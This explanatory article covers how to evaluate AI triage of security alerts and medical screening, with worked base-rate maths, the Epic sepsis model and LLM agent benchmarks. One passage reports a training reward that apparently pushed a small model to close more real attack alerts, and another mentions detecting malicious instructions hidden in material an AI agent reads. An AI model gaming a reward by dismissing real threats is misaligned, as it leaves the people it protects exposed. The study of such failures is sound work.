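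The AI looks better at clearing examinations. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports that the AI rated 58.2% of the mammograms as low risk. That group contained about 6% of the cancers, so a woman in it was roughly a tenth as likely to have cancer as the average woman screened. Chen and colleagues add that the cancers the AI missed tended to be small, and argue that radiologists can probably trust a low-risk result where women return every year. Clearing the examinations below the higher threshold would have missed a quarter of the cancers, but the negative predictive value was 99.8%.

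The right threshold also depends on what an alert leads to, because a flag that prompts a closer look is far less of a burden than one that brings a woman back to the clinic. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes a practice where single readers used an AI with the same three categories. The AI rated 38.7% of examinations as intermediate or elevated, but the call-back rate was 12.8%, compared with 12.3% before the practice began using it.

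### Precision and the base rate

Precision depends on three things: recall *r*, the false-positive rate *f* and the prevalence *p*. Of every *N* alerts, *pN* are real and the tool flags *rpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are harmless, and the tool flags *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Dividing the real flagged alerts by all the flagged alerts gives

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. It is easier to use as a ratio of real alerts to false alarms:

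real : false = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *r*/*f*.

Before triage, the example month has 1 attack for every 999 harmless alerts. Tool A flags 60% of attacks and 1.94% of harmless alerts, so it is 31 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless alert. The alerts it flags therefore include 31 attacks for every 999 false alarms, a precision of 3%. Tool B is only 16 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless alert, so its precision is 1.6%.

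In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson uses the rule to argue that detecting intruders is harder than it looks. He starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of people with a disease and 99% of people without it. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it. Most people guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

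Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records and has two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the prevalence is 20 in a million. He treats ten records as one event, which gives a detector 100,000 events to judge each day.

| Detector's recall | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% |
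| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

When intrusions are rare, 98% of a detector's alarms can be false even if it wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand. Axelsson concludes that false alarms limit what a detector can do more than missed intrusions do. He recommends comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions expected, because dividing by the much larger number of harmless events makes almost any false-positive rate look small. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his target of 1 in 100,000.

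The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion also depends on an assumption about how people respond to false alarms. A security officer who checked all 102 alarms in the last row would catch both intruders. Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring alarms once about half were false. He based this on studies of industrial plants, because nobody had tested it in computer security.

Precision is a poor guide to missed attacks. With the same figures, if recall falls from 100% to 70%, the detector misses three intrusions in ten, but precision falls only from 67% to 58%, or from 2% to 1.4% at the higher false-positive rate. A team that tracks only precision could easily overlook either drop.

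### How rare attacks are in practice

Axelsson had to guess how often intrusions happen, but Yang, Chen and colleagues measured it in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, using data from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois. They compared 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, which arrived at 24,000 to 134,000 a day, with the security team's reports on confirmed attacks. They found the 0.01% prevalence that Ndichu and colleagues cite.

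At that prevalence, tool A's precision falls from 3% to 0.3% and tool B's from 1.6% to 0.16%. Tool B currently flags one harmless alert in 17. For half of its escalated alerts to be real, it would have to reduce that to about one in 10,500 while keeping its 95% recall.

The figure of 0.01% depends on what counts as a real case. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as real only if it broke into a system or did damage. Of the alerts they could classify, at least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule worked as intended but the activity was harmless, such as the centre's own security scans. For a team that also wants to see failed attacks, more than a quarter of these alerts are real, and the base-rate problem largely disappears.

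Recall also depends on whether a team counts alerts or attacks. Eleven attacks succeeded during the period, and four of them set off no network alert that could have revealed them. Yang and colleagues could trace 1,154 alerts to five of the others. One of those five, in which an intruder took over a database server and used it to probe other machines, produced 1,101 of the alerts. A triage tool that escalated only those 1,101 alerts would have a recall of 95% counted by alerts and 20% counted by the five attacks.

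These numbers cover only network alerts from one centre with an unusually open network. A company with a strict firewall may have a different mix of alerts. But the measurement makes it hard to dismiss Axelsson's concern as a product of his assumptions.

### Scores from balanced benchmarks

Public test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than a live queue does, because researchers simulate many attacks in a short time. The effect on precision is large. It also affects the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

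F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table below keeps each tool's recall and false-positive rate fixed and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Precision, tool A | Precision, tool B | F1, tool A | F1, tool B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 97% | 94% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| 0.01% | 0.31% | 0.16% | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Tool B has a much higher F1 score than tool A on the balanced test. At a realistic prevalence, tool A scores almost twice as high as tool B, although neither tool has changed. F1 is always closer to the lower of precision and recall. The lower one is recall for tool A on the balanced test, and precision for both tools at a realistic prevalence. A buyer who sees only the benchmark F1 cannot tell how either tool will perform in use.

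If the vendor also publishes recall and the false-positive rate, the buyer can put its own prevalence into Bayes' rule. This corrects for the number of attacks but not for differences between the test alerts and the buyer's own. Yang and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to divide traffic into benign and malicious, whereas a live queue is full of failed attacks and benign triggers that look malicious and need no response. A model that wasn't tested on such alerts will probably raise more false alarms in use. Yang and colleagues recommend testing at ratios as extreme as 0.01%.

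Such a test needs many harmless alerts. A model that raises no false alarms on 1,000 of them could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.3%, or 300 false alarms per 100,000 harmless alerts.

### When a high AUC hides missed attacks

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for a random one.

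The AUC does not change with prevalence, so it is easier to compare across datasets than precision or F1. But it gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, and a team facing 100,000 alerts can handle only rates of a few percent or less.

Suppose tool C ranks 2% of the harmless alerts (1,998 of them) above all 100 attacks, and the rest below them. Its AUC is 0.98. Tool D ranks 80 attacks at the very top and the other 20 at random, so its AUC is 0.90. A team that can read the top 1,000 alerts finds 80 attacks with tool D and none with tool C.

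Axelsson cut off the horizontal axes of his two ROC charts at false-positive rates of 5% and 0.01%, because the differences that mattered would have been too small to see on a full-width chart.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a good threshold. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) describes the "cybersecurity transformer", a small language model built for security work. One test asked it to spot malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Its AUC was 0.998, close to perfect, but at the threshold of 0.5 that he had set beforehand, it caught only 21 of 165 attacks. At 0.2 it would have caught 88, still with no false alarms on 70 harmless texts.

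Mayoral-Vilches tried the lower thresholds after seeing the results, so those thresholds need testing on new data. Seventy harmless texts are also too few to establish the false-positive rate, since a rate of 4% could still produce no false alarms among them.

### Recall at a threshold the team can afford

Two measures apply directly to the part of the ranking that people will read. *Recall at a fixed false-positive rate* is the share of real cases that a model flags when its threshold is set to flag a fixed share of harmless items, such as 1%. *Recall within a review budget* is the share of real cases that people reach if they read from the top of the ranking until the budget runs out.

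Suppose a model ranks 20 alerts, of which 4 are real and 16 harmless. The table shows where the real ones rank, and the recall and false-positive rate if the team stops reviewing at each point.

| Rank | Alert | Recall so far | False-positive rate so far |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Real | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | Harmless | 25% | 6.25% |
| 3 | Real | 50% | 6.25% |
| 4 | Harmless | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | Harmless | 50% | 18.75% |
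| 6 | Real | 75% | 18.75% |
| 7–13 | Harmless | 75% | 62.5% |
| 14 | Real | 100% | 62.5% |
| 15–20 | Harmless | 100% | 100% |

A false-positive rate of 12.5% allows two harmless alerts, so the team stops at rank 4, where recall is 50%. With a review budget of six alerts, the team reads down to rank 6, where recall is 75%.

Adding harmless alerts to the queue can lower recall within a fixed reading budget without changing recall at a fixed false-positive rate. If every harmless alert had a duplicate with the same score, recall at a 12.5% false-positive rate would still be 50%, but the team would have to read six alerts instead of four to achieve it. Recall within a budget of six alerts would fall from 75% to 50%. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is therefore better for comparing models across organisations, while recall within a budget is better for deciding whether a model suits a particular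 team. Both measure the AI alone, so the team's recall may be lower.

Ndichu and colleagues similarly suggest judging a filter by how much it shortens the queue at a fixed miss rate, and a ranking tool by how well it orders the alerts that analysts can handle in a day. They also recommend comparing a ranking tool with sorting by severity alone. An AI tool can turn out to be no better than a simple method like this.

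Mayoral-Vilches tested ranking methods on 1.59 million alerts, which he combined into 47,064 groups by machine, alert type and five-minute period. Of these groups, 1,621 were labeled as linked to an attack. Each method ranked the groups, and the top 25% in each hour counted as read.

| Ranking | Labelled groups within the budget |
|---|---:|
| Number of alerts in the group | 42.4% |
| Random order (expected) | about 25% |
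| Cybersecurity transformer | 6.0% |

The transformer did much worse than chance, tending to rank the attack groups near the bottom. All three rankings leave about three-quarters of the groups unread, so they would score the same on analyst time saved.

Mayoral-Vilches presents this as a negative result for models given as little information as this one. The transformer's input was the type of alert and a rough range for the count, which left only 181 different descriptions to rank. Models of up to 800 billion parameters did little better on the same input, keeping 5% to 8% of the labelled groups. A triage model that can search the logs might do far better.

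Counting groups also makes the models look worse than counting attacks would. One larger model kept only 7.8% of the labelled groups, but these included at least part of 30 of the 48 attack stages. Ranking by count also has a weakness, because it favours attacks that set off many alerts. The Illinois database attack set off 1,101 alerts and would rank high, but another attack there, which used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, set off only one.

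### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals faced the same problems with a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released the system in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score is above the hospital's threshold.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model, which caught 33%, did less than twice as well as chance. Its precision was 12%, meaning that about one in eight flagged stays involved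 sepsis.

The Michigan researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mainly to how Epic defined a case. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model thus learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already noticed. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after treatment began.

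Later evaluations of the original model varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an average AUC of 0.65. The studies used three different alert thresholds. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses. By Bayes' rule, precision is higher where sepsis is more common if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but here they differed between hospitals.

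Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they found the threshold that gave 60% recall at each one.

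| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for 60% recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version was better than the original at every site. At the same recall, the original's precision was only 7% to 14%. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was rare there, so a larger share of its alerts were false than in Oregon. The thresholds differed too much for one hospital to safely copy another's. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer there.

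The 60% recall figure leaves out some patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would reduce recall there to about 42%. The results may also be biased in the model's favour, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis.

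Doctors may see a higher proportion of false alerts than these figures suggest, because the table counts each hospital stay once, while the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated Epic's model, without local adjustment, both per stay and over time, using 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals. When they counted each stay once, by its highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and the precision was 14.5%. When they checked every hour whether a recent alert had been followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and the precision was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

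Part of the gap arises because the first method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and ignores any earlier false alerts. Tuttle and colleagues consider this too generous, though they acknowledge that the hourly figures depend on the length of the window. Counting by stay suits a one-time decision, such as whether to put a patient on a watch list, while the hourly count is closer to what a nurse responding to each alert would see. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

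## Alerts the AI closes before anyone reads them

Unlike Epic's sepsis model, a language-model agent can search for more evidence before it decides. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a product that runs and refines log searches, then labels an alert a true or false positive. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* describes a similar one. Google's *Agentic Automation* suggests closing an alert automatically if the agent labels it a false positive with high confidence, and giving it to an analyst if the confidence is lower.

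### How an agent investigates an alert

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) presents a simple agent whose steps are easy to follow. The agent starts with a vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", and a summary of half an hour of network logs from a web server.

1. The model chooses up to four ready-made searches, such as a list of the addresses that set off the most alerts. It can also write one search of its own, and it picks keywords to look for in other logs.
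2. Ordinary software runs the searches.
3. The model summarises the results.
4. Using only that summary, the model calls the alert malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for one more round of searches.

In one run, the searches found 286 failed logins for a single user, all from one address, and the model called the alert malicious.

The researchers ran four small models 100 times each on logs from an attack and 100 times each on logs from a quiet period. Without the searches, no model labelled the attack malicious in any run, and one labelled it benign every time. With the searches, the models labelled it malicious in 81% to 100% of runs and benign in 0% to 4%. Every run used the same attack, so these percentages measure how consistently the models labelled it, not how many attacks they would catch. With the searches, GPT-5-mini labelled the attack malicious every time, but it also labelled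 the quiet period uncertain every time, so it would save analysts no reading if they read all the uncertain alerts.

### Why closing needs stronger evidence

If an AI agent escalates a harmless alert, an analyst spends perhaps 10 minutes reading and dismissing it. If the agent closes a real alert, the mistake usually goes uncorrected unless the team rereads a sample of closed alerts. The same is true when an AI wrongly rules out a mammogram before a radiologist sees it.

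Suppose reading an alert takes *r* hours, a missed attack costs *C* hours, and the alert has a probability *p* of being real. Closing it has an expected cost of *pC*, so closing is cheaper only if

*p* < *r*/*C*.

If an alert takes 10 minutes to review and a missed attack counts as 19 hours (the break-even between tools A and B), the agent should close an alert only when the chance of an attack is below 0.9%, which means being more than 99% confident that the alert is harmless. If the agent's confidence is accurate, a rule that closes alerts at 90% confidence makes sense only when a missed attack counts as less than 100 minutes.

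When one alert in 1,000 is real, the average alert meets the 99% standard before anyone investigates it, and the agent's job is to find the few that do not. But if missing an attack means losing 1,000 hours, the highest acceptable chance that a closed alert is real falls to one in 6,000, and the agent needs some evidence that an average alert is harmless before closing it.

### Five agent designs and 1,247 alerts

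Tsegai and colleagues tested whether agents gather that evidence. In ALERT-BENCH, their benchmark released in October 2026, an agent receives one alert and has to search the replayed logs for anything else it needs. It can list related alerts, search for an address or a user, count alerts and look for unusual spikes.

Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack. The intruder set off 126 of them by guessing folder names on a web server and 94 by scanning WordPress, a website publishing program, for flaws. Another three came from a scan for running services, and two from gaining administrator rights. The researchers tested five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. They published some of the figures below, and the rest are calculated from their totals and F1 scores.

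| Design | How it decides | Alerts sent to analysts | Attack alerts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 10.8% | 40.4% | 1 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 9.9% | 51.6% | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 8.5% | 54.2% | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Decides, then criticises and revises its decision | 14.0% | 51.1% | 65 |
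| Chain-of-Verification | Decides, then writes and answers questions to check itself | 10.9% | 70.2% | 69 |

A buyer who judged these designs by analyst time saved would choose Self-Consistency, which missed more than half the attack alerts. A perfect tool would have escalated all 225 attack alerts, or 18.0% of the sample. Any tool that escalated fewer had to miss some attacks, as all five designs did.

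A shortage of analysts does not explain the misses, because the test did not limit how many alerts could be escalated. Direct-Prompt raised one false alarm in 1,022 harmless alerts, so it could have escalated far more readily without burdening analysts. More computation did not help either, as Chain-of-Verification did worst despite using more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt.

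### Why the agents closed real attacks

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those (18.4%) were from the attack. Attack alerts made up almost the same share of the whole sample (18.0%), so closing an alert because the searches found no records was no safer than closing one at random.

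A search can easily return nothing useful during an attack. In a later test, an agent investigating a folder-guessing attack searched for a folder name that the intruder had tried only once. The search returned only the original alert, which the agent then closed. A search for the intruder's address would probably have revealed the other guesses.

Some alerts may leave little evidence to find, so an empty search may be a sign of a hard case rather than the cause of the mistake. But 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%) were escalated by at least one of the five designs, so most could be recognised with the tools available. Sending analysts every alert that any design escalated would have caught those 199 attacks, but it would also have sent them 143 false alarms.

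The agents also investigated no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it. They ran a similar number of searches, and in four of the five designs fewer of the searches before a closure returned any records. The ReAct design averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

Asking an agent to review its own decisions created more mistakes than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 mistakes and creating 79. Most of these changes turned closures into escalations, mainly of harmless alerts. Most were also made without any new records, so the model was usually reinterpreting evidence it already had. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 mistakes and created 132, and it closed many attacks that the agent had first recognised.

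### An agent that has to justify closing

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work among three model roles. The Strategist makes up to five searches and proposes a verdict, citing its evidence. The Adversary receives the verdict and evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. The Judge either decides the verdict or orders another round of searches, up to three rounds total.

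The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing, and a search that finds nothing is not enough by itself.

In one case, a user logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist proposed escalating the alert because the logins looked automated. The Adversary replied that there were no failed logins and no outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

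AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and raised 12 false alarms. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, just above the 18.0% that a perfect tool would have sent. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents, compared with roughly $17 for 10 minutes of an analyst's time at $100 an hour.

The debate between the roles probably did not produce the gain in recall. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to close a harmless alert. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone had the same recall as the full system, 92.6%. Adding the other roles raised precision from 91% to 98% and used more than five times as much text.

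Better instructions may explain much of the improvement. AIDA's instructions describe closing an alert as the higher-stakes decision and warn that, for scanning, the alert itself may be the only evidence. Scanning or guessing caused 223 of the 225 attack alerts. The researchers refined the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, and did not report testing the five earlier designs with those instructions.

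The sample was also unusually easy to sort. Two rules for web server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, beating AIDA. This makes the failures of the five original designs more striking, but it also means the sample did not test whether AIDA can distinguish an intruder's web errors from those caused by a broken link.

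The recording is the smallest of eight in the *AIT Alert Data Set*, with 45,544 of its 2.66 million alerts. Tsegai and colleagues also tried AIDA on a second recording, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms. That is encouraging, but with so few attack alerts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. They did not run the other designs on the second recording.

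GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the simpler designs might miss fewer attacks with current models, which are much stronger. AIDA's performance depends heavily on which model it uses. In the smaller test, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well as GPT-4.1, while an older 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught only 9% of the attack alerts.

### Losing one alert or the whole attack

All 225 attack alerts came from one intrusion, so an analyst who read any of the 134 that Direct-Prompt escalated could have discovered it.

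Suppose a tool closes each attack alert with probability *m*, and an attack sets off *k* alerts. If the mistakes are independent, the tool closes all *k* alerts, and so misses the attack, with probability *m*^*k*. If *m* is 40%, the tool has a 40% chance of missing an attack with one alert and about a 1% chance of missing an attack with five. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar evidence, so the chance of missing the attack with five alerts is somewhere between 1% and 40%.

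High recall for alerts can also hide that a tool missed a whole stage of an attack. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts about folder guessing and WordPress, but missed all three about the scan for running services. It caught three of the four stages, the same as Direct-Prompt. The smaller stages contain too few alerts to compare the designs fairly.

The two ways of counting can rank tools in opposite orders. In the alert-ranking test by Mayoral-Vilches, one model kept 5.7% of the attack-related groups and covered 21 of the 48 attack stages, while another kept 4.8% and covered 24.

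If an evaluation counts an attack as caught whenever any alarm overlaps it, a detector that sounds one continuous alarm gets credit for catching every attack. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026) prevents this by giving each alarm credit for at most one attack.

### Attacks lost in a simulated company

Jérémy Canale counted both alerts and attacks in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, published in November 2026. Canale used Google's public descriptions of its systems to simulate a company with 200 employees, 343 devices and about 415,000 logged events a day. The simulation included 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them.

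Fixed rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Within a limit of ten false alarms a day, they found none. When Canale's system joins related signals into one alert, it therefore gives less weight to rules that fire often. A signal with score *s*, from a rule that fires *f* times a day, has weight

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10),

and raises the current risk *r* to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

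Two signals with weights of 0.5 combine into a risk of 0.75, which is enough for an alert. A rule that fires 90 times a day contributes only a tenth of its score. When limited to ten false alarms a day, this method found 49% of the attacks. Suppressing rules on the accounts and devices where they routinely misfired, and passing part of the risk to linked accounts and devices, raised that to 71%.

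Canale then added a language model to decide which alerts analysts would see. In a two-day run with 73 attacks, the simpler method, without the links, had detected 39 of them. The table shows the results when two of Google's Gemini models triaged that method's alerts.

| Triage | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 32.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
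| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

The first two versions, which used Flash-Lite and Gemini 4, removed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 44% and 31% of the detected attacks, respectively. Recall across all attacks, including those the detectors missed, fell from 53% to 30% with Flash-Lite and 37% with Gemini 4. Gemini 4 is a current model, so wrong closures are not limited to older models.

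A fixed policy on which alerts the model may close can reduce the number of missed attacks. Canale first allowed the model to close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the detectors' risk score was below 0.9. This recovered six of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite had missed. The recommended system also sends the riskiest alerts and rare, severe signals to analysts regardless of the model's decision, and it uses the better detectors, which link accounts and devices.

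Over three simulated periods, these detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy guaranteed that 102 of them would reach analysts. Whether the other 25 did depended on Gemini 4. The model lost none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks still had another alert open. In three new periods, the model lost four of the 128 attacks the detectors found.

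The policy explains only part of the reduction in lost attacks. With the better detectors and no policy, Gemini 4 would have lost four of the 127 attacks, or 3%, compared with 31% with the simpler detectors. Linking accounts and devices creates more alerts for each attack, so wrongly closing one is less likely to leave the attack with none. The extra alerts also take time to read, but Canale's count of false alarms excludes duplicate alerts about real attacks.

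Canale also trained a small model to triage alerts, using a reward that may have encouraged the model to close them. Leaving aside points for citing evidence, the model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned 0.5 for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a harmless alert to review. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it to review earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore earns more whenever *p* is below 40%, a threshold far above the 0.9% limit calculated earlier.

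Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had not seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs. Canale treats the reward as a possible explanation for the increase, because a fivefold penalty for closing attacks reduced wrong closures in one comparison but not in another.

The simulation has complete logs and about 49 attacks a day in the triage tests, far more than a real company of 200 people would see. Even so, the detectors often failed on unfamiliar attacks. In the first three periods, the full system found 88% of the attacks its rules had been adjusted to catch and 17% of other types. Gemini 4 did not change either figure.

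### Why Amazon's agent missed so few attacks

Amazon Web Services reported a much lower miss rate in April 2026. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested the company's own agent on 794 cases, 475 of them real attacks. The agent caught all but 14 of the attacks (97.1%) and correctly rejected 73.4% of the 319 harmless cases.

One likely reason is that this agent escalates much more readily. It wrongly escalated 26.6% of harmless cases, compared with 0.1% to 6.8% for the five designs in ALERT-BENCH. In the example month of 100,000 alerts, that rate would produce about 26,600 false alarms, while AIDA's rate of 1.2% would produce about 1,200 with almost the same recall.

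Begimher and colleagues chose a score that gives recall nine times the weight of rejecting false alarms. They argue that a missed attack does more harm and more often reflects poor reasoning, whereas a false alarm may reflect reasonable caution.

The share of cases that were real also differs. It was about 60% in the Amazon cases and 18% in ALERT-BENCH, and is perhaps 0.01% in a live queue. Even within one recording, the share can vary widely depending on the detector. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) counts the alerts from two detectors in the recording behind ALERT-BENCH's main test. The attack caused 33% of one detector's alerts and about 0.5% of the other's.

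Recall can change with the kind of case, though prevalence alone does not change it. Amazon's researchers recreated 129 patterns from the company's incident response records and used a language model to produce variations. Responders had already handled these incidents, which left a trail of evidence such as stolen credentials and copied files. Many ALERT-BENCH alerts instead concern a single failed web request. Engineers also rejected about 15% of the variations because they were unrealistic or left too little evidence, and these rejections would remove some of the hardest cases.

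The agent searched the records of Amazon's cloud services, which don't show what happens inside a machine. It still caught 96.3% of attacks involving malicious files, but dismissed only 47.8% of the harmless cases in that category. When the evidence was limited, it tended to escalate alerts, while the agents in ALERT-BENCH tended to close them.

Models also do better when someone else finds the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave models 100 alerts, half of them real, and a selected recording of network traffic for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 real alerts and rejected 46 of the 50 false alarms. This suggests much of the difficulty in ALERT-BENCH was finding the right evidence, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also newer than GPT-4.1.

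Language models sometimes lean towards flagging activity rather than closing alerts. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models asked to look for attacks in security logs often reported harmless activity, partly because of unusual file and program names.

Amazon's figures for human analysts (85% to 90% of attacks caught and 70% to 80% of false alarms rejected) come from operational data rather than the same 794 cases, so they do not show that the agent is better than people. Comparing 97.1% with 59.6% does not show that the agent is better than Direct-Prompt either. That would require running both on the same cases and comparing their recall at the same false-positive rate.

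## How people's judgment changes when the AI is wrong

The tests of Amazon's agent and the ALERT-BENCH designs measured the AI working alone. In practice, people still read some of the items an AI has sorted, and they usually see its verdict when they do. Seeing the verdict mostly helps their judgment when the AI is right, but when the AI is wrong, people make mistakes they would not have made without it.

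Automation bias is the tendency to follow what a machine reports, or fails to report, despite other available evidence against it. Much of the early research took place in flight simulators. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a simulated fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

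Following a wrong instruction like this is an error of commission. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a pilot overlooks a slow loss of height that shows on the altimeter but sets off no alarm. In triage, an analyst who accepts a false alarm makes an error of commission, and one who misses an attack that the AI did not flag makes an error of omission.

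Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. An analyst who closes an alert marked "harmless" without opening the log shows the weak form. One who opens the log, finds hundreds of failed logins and still closes the alert shows the strong form. Making the log easier to open might help the first analyst but would do little for the second. Neither label fits an analyst who had no time to check, which is a staffing problem.

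### Why silence is the more dangerous error

A false alarm gives the reader something specific to check, such as a spot on an image or a line in a log, whereas a cancer the AI misses does not. If the reader accepts a false alarm, later tests usually expose the mistake.

Analysts who read closed alerts also get very little practice at catching the AI's misses. An analyst who read 100 closed alerts every working day would come across a real attack about once every 188 working days with tool B from the example month, and about once every 25 with tool A. With a better tool, the analyst's experience more often confirms that closed alerts are harmless.

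*MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence of safety, regardless of how often the system misses things. Karraz and Shahin expect this trust to grow as a system builds a good record. They also expect incident reports to overlook it, because a report will record that a doctor missed a diagnosis but not that the AI raised no alert. They derived these ideas from earlier research and did not test them, but experiments with radiologists and security analysts support part of the argument.

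### Calculating team recall

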